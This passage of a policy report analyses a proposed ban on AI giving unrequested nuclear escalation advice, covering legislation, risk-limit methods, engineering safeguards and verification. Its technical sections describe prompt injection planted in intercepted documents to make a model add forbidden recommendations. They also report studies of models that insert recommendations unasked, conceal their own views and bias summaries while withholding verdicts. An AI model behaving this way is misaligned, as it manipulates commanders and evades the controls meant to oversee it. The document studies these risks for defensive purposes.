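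Two American bills contain parts of this rule. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, would make one designated commander accountable for each engagement, no matter how much AI contributed to it. The commander would have to carry out an "independent review and analysis" before using force against previously unauthorised targets. Senator Gillibrand's bill would give the accountable person access to the information needed to understand a system's recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". Both bills concern the person who decides, and neither restricts who or what may start the discussion.

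### The nearest proposals

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. None would ban unrequested advice about alerts.

| Text | Most relevant restriction | Effect on unrequested advice to raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill, March | AI for launching or detonating nuclear weapons | None |
| Gillibrand's bill, June | AI for selecting nuclear targets or carrying out a launch | Allows it, perhaps after senior officials approve the system |
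| Schiff's bill, June | Weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action | Regulates it only if the software is part of a weapon system and supports decisions to use force |
| Senate committee's draft defence act, June | AI for any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation | None |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban three military uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance, but the only nuclear use among them is launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) justifies the bans by arguing that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI. The wording of Schiff's bill comes closest to a ban on escalation recommendations, because it names systems that "recommend" courses of action. But it would probably not cover a headquarters program that advises dispersing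 bombers, since the program is not a weapon and dispersal is not a use of force.

Gillibrand's bill, by contrast, would make it Pentagon policy that AI may support "recommendations", provided that it does not replace accountable human judgment in high-consequence uses. A senior official would have to approve each high-consequence use in writing before deployment. The bill mentions NC3 as a possible high-consequence use, but the only nuclear uses that the Secretary of Defense must designate are selecting targets and carrying out a launch or detonation. The Secretary would therefore decide whether software that advises on alerts needs approval.

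*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee left Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting out of its draft. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon even more discretion. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

An international proposal deals with advice more directly. From 2022 to 2024, experts from the five recognised nuclear powers met under the Normandy P5 Initiative, which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, helped to run. The group and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, then published the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). It contains four measures that bear on machine advice:

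- States would use AI only to support decisions, and humans would control the "initiation and execution of all nuclear decisions", including the assessment of what AI tells them.
- Where a warning or decision-support system used probabilistic AI, commanders would have another source to compare it with.
- An air gap, meaning a physical separation between networks, would keep the launch command apart from early warning and decision support.
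- The five powers would jointly declare that humans remain responsible for nuclear decision-making, including the systems that support it.

The phrase "all nuclear decisions" is broad enough to include alerts, and a machine that makes an unprompted recommendation has arguably initiated a decision. But the framework also lists real-time recommendations among the useful outputs of decision-support systems. It can fairly be read to let a machine recommend an alert unprompted, as long as a human assesses the recommendation afterwards. The requirement for a second source is closer to the doctrinal rule, but it would apply to the commander's information and not to the reasons for a proposal.

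The framework describes transparency about algorithms between rivals as possibly "utopian" and predicts that verification will be particularly difficult. It also relies on explainability, a term that Russia does not want in international agreements, according to the Arms Control Association. A text that named a specific forbidden act could avoid the term.

Kimball would go further than the framework on software. His firebreaks would block any action leading to nuclear use "or escalation without human approval", and he would keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The word "escalation" covers alerts, but the safeguard is still human approval, so a machine could propose an alert for a human to approve.

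### A limit on accident risk instead

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think rules of this kind are the wrong approach. No one can tell from a promise of human control how likely an accident is, and they argue that such a promise can create a false sense of security. They propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and that each state decide how to stay below it.

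The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once prescribed specific safety features for reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island they relied more on calculated risk, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark that the chance of a large radioactive release should be less than 1 in a million per year of reactor operation. The regulator explains the approach with the example of a parachute. The rule would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the manufacturer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

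For nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree, which maps how one failure leads to another. Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist. Automatic checks or operators looking at the original data may catch the error. If both fail, the false data become the basis for a recommendation to strike. Multiplying the probabilities along that path gives the risk from this kind of error, and adding the risks from all the paths gives the total.

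Some invented numbers show what the method can and cannot do. Suppose software invents a threat 10 times a year, automatic checks miss 1 case in 100, and operators miss 1 in 10 of the rest. False data then reach commanders about once a century:

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year.

Suppose a system leads commanders to raise the nuclear alert needlessly once every hundred years, and 1 in 100,000 of these alerts ends in a launch. The risk of accidental launch is then 1 in 10 million per year, which is exactly Saltini and Pan's limit. A limit on launches alone would allow these alerts, so states would need a second limit to restrict them.

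The result also depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000, which nobody can measure. If it were 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, the risk would be a hundred times over the limit. The checks may not be independent either. If operators look at data that the same software has processed, they may miss every error that the automatic checks miss, which would raise the risk tenfold. Observation cannot confirm a rate below 1 in 10 million per year, because doing so with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years without an accident. Reactor engineers can draw on thousands of reactor-years of experience, and they do not face an enemy who adapts to their safety systems.

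Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They say the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. They also point out that reactor regulators kept the practice of layering several safeguards, and kept some fixed rules for cases where nobody could define a measurable goal. Unrequested advice on alerts looks like such a case. A ban could be one layer in a system that analysts also assess as a whole, and the event tree would help them find the paths where the ban would make the most difference.

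### Choosing a legal form

The same sentence would have different effects in a speech, a statute and a treaty. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Form | Speed | Force | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | Weeks, once leaders agree | Political only | Very easy: a later government can drop it or stop repeating it |
| Joint statement | Months or years | Political, but another government has a stake in it | Easy, though the other government may object |
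| Military directive | Months | Binds officers and the officials who buy software | Easy, and possibly secret |
| National statute | A year or more | Binds the government under domestic law | Hard: the legislature must change it |
| Treaty | Several years | Binds states under international law | Moderate: usually a formal notice and a waiting period |

A directive is the form most likely to change what happens in a command post, because it can name particular systems, officers and procedures. But it is also easy to undo. The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite it, Liang reports. A secret directive also gives a rival no reassurance.

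A statute lasts longer, but how long depends on where Congress puts it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* distinguishes provisions that Congress repeats in each year's defence act from those it writes into Title 10, the permanent code of military law, which stay in force until Congress changes them. A president might object that Congress has no authority to decide what advice reaches the commander-in-chief. Congress could reduce that problem by refusing to fund software that gives the forbidden advice. The failed 2023 bill against autonomous launch used this method, according to the summary in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

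American law has become more important because companies are less able to restrict military use of their AI models by contract. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A company that sold a model on those terms could not forbid the Pentagon from using it for advice on alerts, so any limit would have to come from the government.

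A statute can also influence a rival without a negotiation. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues that writing human oversight into American law would be a confidence-building measure towards China, at a time when Beijing was setting conditions for nuclear talks, such as concessions on Taiwan. She calls such a law "essential but insufficient". Chinese officials could read the statute, but they would still have to trust that the United States applied it to secret systems.

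A treaty would have the greatest formal force but is the least likely option to succeed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House doubts that the superpower model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers. The United Nations forum on autonomous weapons could not easily take over the task because its mandate covers only conventional weapons, according to a Future of Life Institute policy primer. States can also withdraw from treaties, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

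The most practical order is probably to start with a directive, announce its central rule publicly, and then seek a statute. Other governments could join through a joint statement once they had a text to copy. Before any of this, a government would need to know which of its systems already generate escalation recommendations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new, AI-informed review of its nuclear safeguards, which could include an inventory of advisory software.

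### Precise words and vague ones

Critics can object that the ban fails whether its text is precise or vague. If it is precise, designers know exactly what to avoid and can replace "raise the alert" with a coloured light, treat a standing instruction as a request, or move the advice into the standing orders that officers follow when an alarm sounds. A vague text covers all these workarounds in principle, but each government can interpret it to permit whatever it already does.

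The American experience with vague wording supports the second half of the objection. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), repeats the phrase, barring AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". But the committee added specific requirements, including human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of how it selected targets.

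Drafters of a nuclear ban could combine the two in the same way. A general sentence would state the purpose of keeping machines from prompting nuclear alerts. The repaired narrow clause would give engineers a rule they could apply, and an annex would work through cases such as A to H. If a designer then replaced the forbidden words with a coloured light, other officials could object on the basis of the general sentence and check the annex to see how the drafters had judged that substitution. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards.

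The five recognised nuclear powers already have a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which the Future of Life Institute's framework would extend to AI. Defining "recommendation" and "request" there would be a modest step, and it might partly answer Russia's complaint about undefined terms. Precise definitions need not go out of date quickly. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries adopt AI matters more than how fast AI improves, and that agreements can refer to testing standards that commercial developers have already published.

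No wording can rule out every workaround, because a military that wants to use its software to encourage alerts can always find a signal that its officers understand and the text does not mention. A minimum red line is more useful for a military that does not want this but might otherwise drift into it through successive software updates.

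## How a ban could be built into the systems

A military that wants to comply with a ban can build much of it into its software, so that officers do not have to catch forbidden advice during a crisis. How much it can build in depends mainly on the type of software. Engineers can check in advance every message that a simple program could send, but they cannot do this for a language model.

### Limiting what a program can send

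A classifier sorts its input into categories that people have chosen in advance. Suppose a missile-warning classifier fills in a form with four fields: the type of event (ICBM launch, submarine missile launch, space launch, falling debris, natural heat source or unknown), the confidence (low, medium or high), one of 20 regions, and which of three sensor networks detected the event. Three networks allow seven combinations, so the program can send

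6 × 3 × 20 × 7 = 2,520 different messages.

Engineers can print all 2,520 messages the program can choose from and confirm that none proposes a step or names an alert level. Strange sensor data might make the program choose the wrong message, but could not make it write a new one.

A correctly formatted message can still be false. In June 1980, a faulty chip put false numbers of missiles into such messages. Engineers also cannot change standing orders that tie an alert to a permitted message. The program needs the "unknown" category because it would otherwise have to put every unforeseen event into a familiar one.

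Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software with transparent and predictable reasoning, according to Mishra and Reiner. Such software includes deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. But predictable software can still give advice, as some expert systems do. Engineers could search an expert system's stored rules and delete any that produce advice to raise readiness. They would also have to stop the system from adding rules while in use, because such systems can improve with experience, according to Mishra and Reiner.

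### Why a language model is harder to restrict

| | Classifier with fixed messages | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | A list that engineers can read in full | Practically unlimited text |
| How engineers apply the ban | Leave advice off the list | Train the model, filter its text and test the result |
| What a successful check establishes | No input can produce forbidden wording | Forbidden wording was rare or absent in the tests |
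| Remaining problems | Wrong messages, and officers who treat them as orders | The same, plus advice in wording nobody foresaw |

Training makes a model less likely to recommend escalation but does not remove its ability to do so. A filter is a second program that blocks forbidden text before anyone sees it. A simple filter that looked for "disperse" near "bombers" would miss "the aircraft would be safer elsewhere". It would also block an accurate report that a rival had dispersed its own bombers.

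Testing can only put an upper limit on how often the model breaks the rule. If testers try 3,000 varied inputs and find no forbidden advice, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a headquarters that generates 200 summaries a day could still receive forbidden advice every five days. A filter that catches 99 percent of it would stretch that to once every 500 days, but only if the filter's failures are independent of the model's. Advice worded indirectly enough to survive training may well get past the filter too. The estimate also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test, and a real crisis may produce very different ones.

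Engineers can avoid much of this by making the language model fill in a form, with software that blocks any word the form does not allow. The wording is then as safe as a classifier's. But the model can no longer explain an unfamiliar situation in its own words, and that ability is probably why a military would have wanted a language model.

### How well models hold back

Two studies give some idea of how models behave, although neither measured how often a model gives advice after being told not to. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific and medical texts from ten models and checked, among other things, whether each summary turned a description into a recommendation. That is close to the failure the ban is meant to prevent, because the user had asked only for a summary. One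 abstract described results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and the model's summary said the diet "should be considered".

Four older models turned descriptions into recommendations in 0.5 to 5 percent of their summaries of 200 abstracts, depending on the model and the prompt. When the prompt simply requested a summary, all four made the reverse change more often. But telling two of them not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the added recommendations, from 3 to 7 for one model and from 5 to 10 for the other. The counts are small and newer models have replaced all of these, but the result is a reason not to rely on an instruction alone. Minimizing the randomness of the output helped more, cutting the odds of overly broad conclusions of all kinds by about three quarters.

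In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 220 questions that have no agreed answer. They first made each model choose a side. In a new conversation, a user then leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking it through. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46 percent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user and the model agreed. Of all the replies that argued against the user, 85 percent did not disclose that the model had its own view.

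On public policy questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B withheld an overall verdict in about 88 percent of their replies, while the other four models did so in at most a quarter. Training can therefore make a model withhold its verdict most of the time without being told to. A ban would need a much higher rate, which an explicit instruction might or might not achieve.

A model that gives no verdict may still favour one side. When Pradhan and colleagues forced models to make a choice on the same policy questions, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4 percent. A summary of overnight intelligence could likewise contain no forbidden words and still favour a higher alert through the facts it emphasised.

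Engineers may eventually be able to detect this from a model's internal activity. One model followed its users' political views almost perfectly, but Pradhan and colleagues could still identify the model's own side from its internal activity with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. Pushing against that signal reversed the advice in two of the three models whose internals they could access. But at full strength, the push garbled about half of one model's replies, so the method is far from ready for use in a command post.

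### Separating assessment from orders

If engineers keep assessment software apart from the systems that handle alert orders, its output cannot become an order unless a person acts on it. They could separate the two with an air gap, or with one-way links that carry sensor data into the software and its results only to a display.

This separation is hard to maintain across the many systems in American NC3, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes as spread across several services and commands. Every connection between these systems is a possible way around the separation, and STRATCOM's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional work more closely would add connections. Having fewer connections would also help limit complex and unpredictable interactions among AI systems, which CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists as one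 of the main technical challenges.

Separation is much better at preventing machines from ordering alerts than at preventing them from recommending alerts. In June 1980 the controller looked at a screen and gave the order himself, which an air gap would not have prevented. Engineers could also keep the state's alert criteria out of the assessment program, so that a classifier could not report that the situation met them. A language model could still draw on a good deal of material about DEFCON levels from its training data.

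### Showing uncertainty and raw sources

An officer who reads "Probable ICBM launch, medium confidence; two satellites report heat, radars have not yet reported" has a reason to wait that the message "ICBM launch" would not give. Mishra and Reiner describe predictive software that combines many streams of data and attaches confidence intervals to its threat assessments.

Those intervals cover only the errors that the program can measure. A program would probably have given the simulated attack data of November 1979 a high confidence score. Engineers can check a program against real launches, but they have no real attacks to check it against. A sensible rule would therefore let software give a probability that an object is a missile, but not that an enemy has decided to attack.

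Raw data are of limited use to someone who has only a few minutes, because nobody could look through the output of the 300 sensors that feed NORAD's Pathfinder program in that time. It would be more practical to show the two or three sources that most affect the result, along with any that contradict it.

### How advice can enter from outside NC3

All of these measures apply to software that engineers know is part of the nuclear system. Shanahan worries about tools that seem unrelated to it, such as programs that find objects in images and language models that staff use for mission analysis. Their output can shape a nuclear assessment without the decision-makers knowing that AI was involved. An invented example shows how:

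1. An image-analysis program in a conventional intelligence unit compares two satellite pictures of a missile base. It reports, with 70 percent confidence, that nine launchers have left.
2. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's reports. The summary reads "nine launchers have left the base", without the 70 percent.
3. A planner at a regional headquarters gives the summary to another language model and asks for an overview of threats to nearby air bases. The model adds, unasked, that the aircraft there should disperse. Some of them can carry nuclear bombs.
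4. The planner skims the overview and puts it in the regional command's daily report.
5. An officer preparing a briefing for STRATCOM's commander copies one line from that report: "Regional command favours dispersing aircraft."

The commander sees a sentence typed by a person and backed by the authority of a regional command, but no NC3 component has recommended anything. A ban that applies to anyone with the power to raise readiness would still cover the advice, because nobody asked for it or judged it. Fixed messages and air gaps inside NC3 would not have stopped it, however, because people carried the text across.

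The same two pictures might also reach the briefing through an ally's report and a separate intelligence summary. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 percent beforehand and each independent report multiplies the odds by five. One report raises the chance to about 5 percent, and three raise it to about 56 percent. If all three reports come from the same two pictures, the chance is still about 5 percent, but the commander has no way of knowing that they share a source.

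### Labels and disclosure rules

A label that stayed with the text would help with both problems. It could record the software and its version, the original data, the level of confidence, and whether a person had requested and checked the output. The officer in the last step would then have learned that a language model had produced the advice unprompted. The label would also have shown that three reports relied on one pair of pictures, which matters for any rule that requires two independent sources.

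Labels are easy to lose. Engineers can make a program keep the label when someone copies and pastes text, but not when someone retypes it or reads it out over the telephone. If most intelligence passes through some form of AI, a label reading only "AI" would also be too common to be useful. The label should therefore distinguish a program that measured a missile's path from a model that wrote a conclusion.

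Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. In the example, the planner did not know the overview would be used for this, and Shanahan acknowledges that material written for other purposes can reach nuclear planners without attribution. His rule also would not cover the image-analysis program, which is not generative. To cover every step, disclosure would have to start with the first person to use an AI tool on any report that might reach nuclear staff. That is a heavy burden, but it might have been justified in the spring of 2026, when a label on the false report about a Chinese ship could have prompted someone to check it.

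It is less clear that disclosure protects the reader. Pradhan and colleagues argue for disclosure but concede that it will not neutralise a model's influence. They cite research on AI that tells users what they want to hear. In that research, warnings changed people's opinion of the AI but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. A commander who is told that a recommendation came from a language model may still find it hard to ignore.

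Labels would therefore be more useful before the briefing reaches the commander. A named officer could use them to find unrequested machine advice, and either remove it or present it as their own view. The officer would have no time to do this after a missile warning, but advice in daily reports is mostly a danger in crises that last for days.

### Recording what each person saw

Without a record, nobody can establish afterwards whether a recommendation was requested. A useful log entry would go well beyond the text of the message:

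| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output exactly as displayed | "Probable ICBM launch, medium confidence", in amber |
| Recipient and time | Duty officer, 02:14:07 |
| Request that led to it | None |
| Human check before delivery | None |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Sources | Two satellites; no radar report |
| Text that a filter blocked | None |
| Recipient's next step | Called the radar site, 02:14:40 |

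The log should record the colour shown to officers, because they may have learned to treat it as a signal. It should also record any text a filter blocks, because a sudden rise in blocked advice is an early warning that the model's behaviour has changed. If a system reassesses the same situation every hour, the log should include the results that nobody saw, so that reviewers can tell whether an urgent recommendation was one answer among many.

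Logs miss conversations and paper notes, and they cannot stop bad advice when it is given. They could even make officers more likely to follow it, because every refusal is recorded. A military could reduce that pressure by keeping the logs out of promotion decisions. Logs are also of limited use as proof to outsiders, because the entries would reveal how well the warning system works.

### Testing and retesting

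Tests before deployment should resemble the conditions of use. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI in NC3, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, proposes measuring how often models invent information when given data like those used in service, even if the data are highly sensitive. It also recommends trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on the software and its operators together. Testers could count unrequested recommendations in the same trials.

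Simulated attacks are especially relevant to language models. The threats FAS lists include prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model will process. An enemy could plant a sentence in documents it expects the other side to intercept, causing a model to add a recommendation its developers had trained it not to give.

Crisis exercises are the best way to test the route through conventional tools. Planners could put a harmless, marked recommendation into an intelligence tool at the start of an exercise, then check whether it reached the nuclear briefing and whether its label was still attached. If it arrived, they would have found a gap, but if it did not, they would know only that one route was closed on one occasion. Shanahan calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis.

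The United States would not need a new institution to check for machine advice. GovInfo, the government's online publisher of laws, lists US Code provisions on an annual assessment of the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control and on participation in STRATCOM's deterrence exercises. The check would fit naturally into either one.

A new model version, or a change to a prompt, a data source or even a display colour, can invalidate earlier test results. Engineers can recheck a classifier by going through the list of messages again, but a language model's 3,000 clean results apply only to the old version, so testers have to start over. Computers can repeat such tests overnight, but exercises with senior officers may happen only once a year. A cautious military would therefore freeze its models between exercises, apart from urgent security fixes, and keep the previous version ready to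 restore. It would also avoid software that keeps learning in service, since testers would never have examined the version in use.

A series of small updates can gradually move a system from summarizing toward recommending. One update might add a heading for "key implications" to a summary, and the next might change that heading to "considerations for the commander". Because each change is minor, testers should compare every update with the version that officials first approved as well as with the previous version.

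### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, based its proposal for AI-informed reviews on the existing practice of fail-safe reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes these as periodic, comprehensive reviews of a state's nuclear weapon systems to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Typical safeguards include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one can launch or detonate a weapon alone.

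The United States has held two failsafe reviews. The first, by a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, produced more than 50 steps in 1992 (Andreasen, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, 2024). Congress ordered the second in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. According to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022), its scope was the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. One aim was to prevent mistaken nuclear use after a false warning. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, but the findings do not appear to be public. The published scope does not mention AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers looked at software that gives advice.

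Isabelle Williams, who made NTI's case in September 2026, argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. She adds that developers of advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. AI is also entering through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review of command and control alone would miss much of its influence.

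A state can hold a fail-safe review without negotiating with anyone, which makes it one of the easier measures to adopt. NTI and its partners have held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But a review every thirty years is of little use for software that changes every few months. Fail-safe reviews also concentrate on the use of nuclear weapons, so they may overlook needless alerts that end without it. To support the ban, a review's mandate would have to include changes in alert status and the conventional military tools whose output reaches nuclear commanders.

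## Why compliance is hard to verify in classified systems

A government can use a fail-safe review to learn what its own software does, but its rivals start with almost no information. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that how each country's military is integrating AI is "a well-kept secret", and that people outside government are asking how to ensure that states keep their promises. That is the purpose of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement.

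### Four questions an outsider might ask

| Question | Evidence needed | Why a reassuring answer may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software have the forbidden function? | Code, lists of possible messages, test results | The state may have other programs, or install a new version tomorrow |
| Is the function switched on? | Settings of the live system | An operator can change them after the inspector leaves |
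| Has the system used it? | Logs of what appeared on screens and who had asked for it | The state writes and keeps the logs |
| Did humans judge for themselves? | What officers knew, considered and did | Careful judgment and routine approval can look the same |

Finding code that can recommend escalation does not prove a violation, because the ban allows advice that an officer has requested. A program that can recommend dispersing bombers when asked contains nearly everything it needs to do so unasked. Inspecting code is most informative for simple software, such as a classifier with a fixed list of messages.

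Inspecting code cannot show whether officers judged a system's recommendations for themselves. The same program, with the same settings, could comply with the ban in a headquarters where an officer weighs each recommendation before passing it on and violate it in one where the officer forwards them unread. Logs would show if an officer forwarded forty recommendations in a minute, too fast to have weighed each one, but if the officer took three minutes over one, the logs would not show whether they spent that time considering it or doing something else. Inspectors could interview officers or watch exercises, but the officers would know what the inspectors hoped to find and could act accordingly.

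### What stands in the way

Lin points out that states could generally see the weapons limited under earlier nuclear arms control, since satellites can watch submarines and missile silos under construction. Software gives no such outward sign. Lin argues that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and that a determined adversary could easily disguise its purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

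Compliance is also hard to verify because software can be changed quickly. In a study of technologies with both military and civilian uses, *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) include the time a state needs to convert a permitted item into a forbidden one among the factors that affect how easily cheating can be detected. A shipyard takes years to build a battleship, but engineers can replace software in hours, and an operator can change a setting in seconds. Suppose inspectors make four one-day surprise visits a year, and a state switches on unrequested advice only during a thirteen-day crisis. The chance that any visit falls within the crisis is about 14 percent, assuming the state still admits inspectors then. If an operator can switch the function off while the inspectors are signing in, the chance of catching it is close to zero.

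The forbidden and permitted versions of a system may differ only in whether a screen shows recommendations automatically or on request. Cold War negotiators had a similar problem with anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe recount that Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that these overlaps made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban.

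Even a state that fully complied with the ban would have good reason to refuse an unrestricted inspection, because inspectors would learn far more than whether it complied. They might discover how strong a signal must be before the software reports an attack, which sensors it weights most heavily and how it handles conflicting readings. An enemy could use this information to hide a real attack or to trigger an alert with false data. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) warns that the move from analog to digital NC3 brings "unprecedented vulnerabilities" in cyber, space and electronic systems, and a thorough inspection could expose some of them.

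### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states spend heavily on weapons, even when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off, because inspectors checking compliance would also see things that would help the inspecting side win a war. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

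An agreement must therefore meet two requirements. It needs enough transparency to make cheating a bad bet, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove this with a bargaining model, which can be simplified as follows. Let *q* be the chance that others discover cheating, *R* what the cheater loses if the agreement collapses, and *G* what it gains by cheating. A state keeps its word if

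*q* × *R* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *q* ≥ *G* / *R*.

Let *q*ₘₐₓ be the chance of discovery when the state is as open as it can safely be. An agreement is possible only if *G* / *R* is no greater than *q*ₘₐₓ. Suppose a state can safely accept a 20 percent chance of discovery, and the agreement is worth 10 to it. If cheating would gain it 1, a 10 percent chance is enough to deter it, and an agreement can work. If cheating would gain it 5, deterring it takes a 50 percent chance, which would require more openness than is safe.

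Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq is the more worrying case for nuclear command. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that had concealed the programmes, because that office also protected Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

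Applied to NC3, the theory works out like this:

1. *What outsiders can see without help.* Satellites show nothing of the software. Spies, intercepted messages and leaks might reveal something, more often in the United States, where commanders testify in public and the Pentagon announces some of its programmes, than in Russia or China.
2. *How tempting it is to cheat.* States that depend on silo missiles and short warning have the most to gain from unrequested advice.
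3. *Whether cheating reveals itself.* In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that succeeds in arming wants others to know, since new weapons give it bargaining power. A state with secret advisory software has no such motive, so a violation could last for years.
4. *What inspection would expose.* The danger depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being inspected. For NC3 these include the workings of missile warning and the leaders' means of ordering retaliation.
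5. *Whether a narrower inspection would do.* In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors less access. The Americans had also devised a sensor for a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

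No existing sensor can confirm that commanders have received no unrequested advice to escalate while revealing nothing else about the system. The limited software inspections described in *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are meant to establish whether a system contains AI and whether that AI could control regulated functions. They would help show what the software can do, but not how officers use it. A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" could in principle verify compliance without revealing secrets, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had infiltrated the inspection team, as the CIA did with inspection teams in Iraq.

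Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapon technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Agreements do worst in what they call the "dead zone", where the uses look alike and the technology is widely used. Of the five technologies in that zone, which include drones and cyber weapons, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has major verification problems. Software in NC3 has much the same traits, but the comparison is only an analogy because Vaynman and Volpe left out supporting technologies such as communications. They suspect that states have less to gain from jointly limiting them.

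If a state badly wants unrequested advice and would give it up only in exchange for a rival's proven restraint, the ban therefore falls into the gap between the two requirements. For a state that doesn't want the advice, *G* is zero or less, and no inspection is necessary. Coe and Vaynman set that case aside as uninteresting, since a state that doesn't want to arm needs no agreement to stop it. It may be the most important case for this ban, because it is far from clear that most nuclear states would want machines to give unrequested advice.

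### Two earlier pledges without inspectors

States have made nuclear promises before that nobody could fully check. The closest parallel was a promise to change a computer setting. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would "detarget" their strategic missiles by 30 May, so that in normal times neither country would operate its nuclear forces as if the two were adversaries (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types held no targeting information, and the older Minuteman III, whose computer needed a constant reference, was aimed at the open ocean. Either country could reverse the change in seconds or minutes.

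Outsiders had no way to observe compliance with detargeting. *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (1997) quotes a letter in which Defense Secretary William Perry conceded that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting." The Pentagon said in 1998 that American forces had been detargeted since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* reported that Russia did not let outside observers confirm its new settings and that its military leaders said readiness had not suffered. The commander of Russia's missile forces told CBS in 1995 that he could retarget most of his missiles "in a matter of minutes". Nobody could show that Russia had complied, though none of this is evidence that it cheated.

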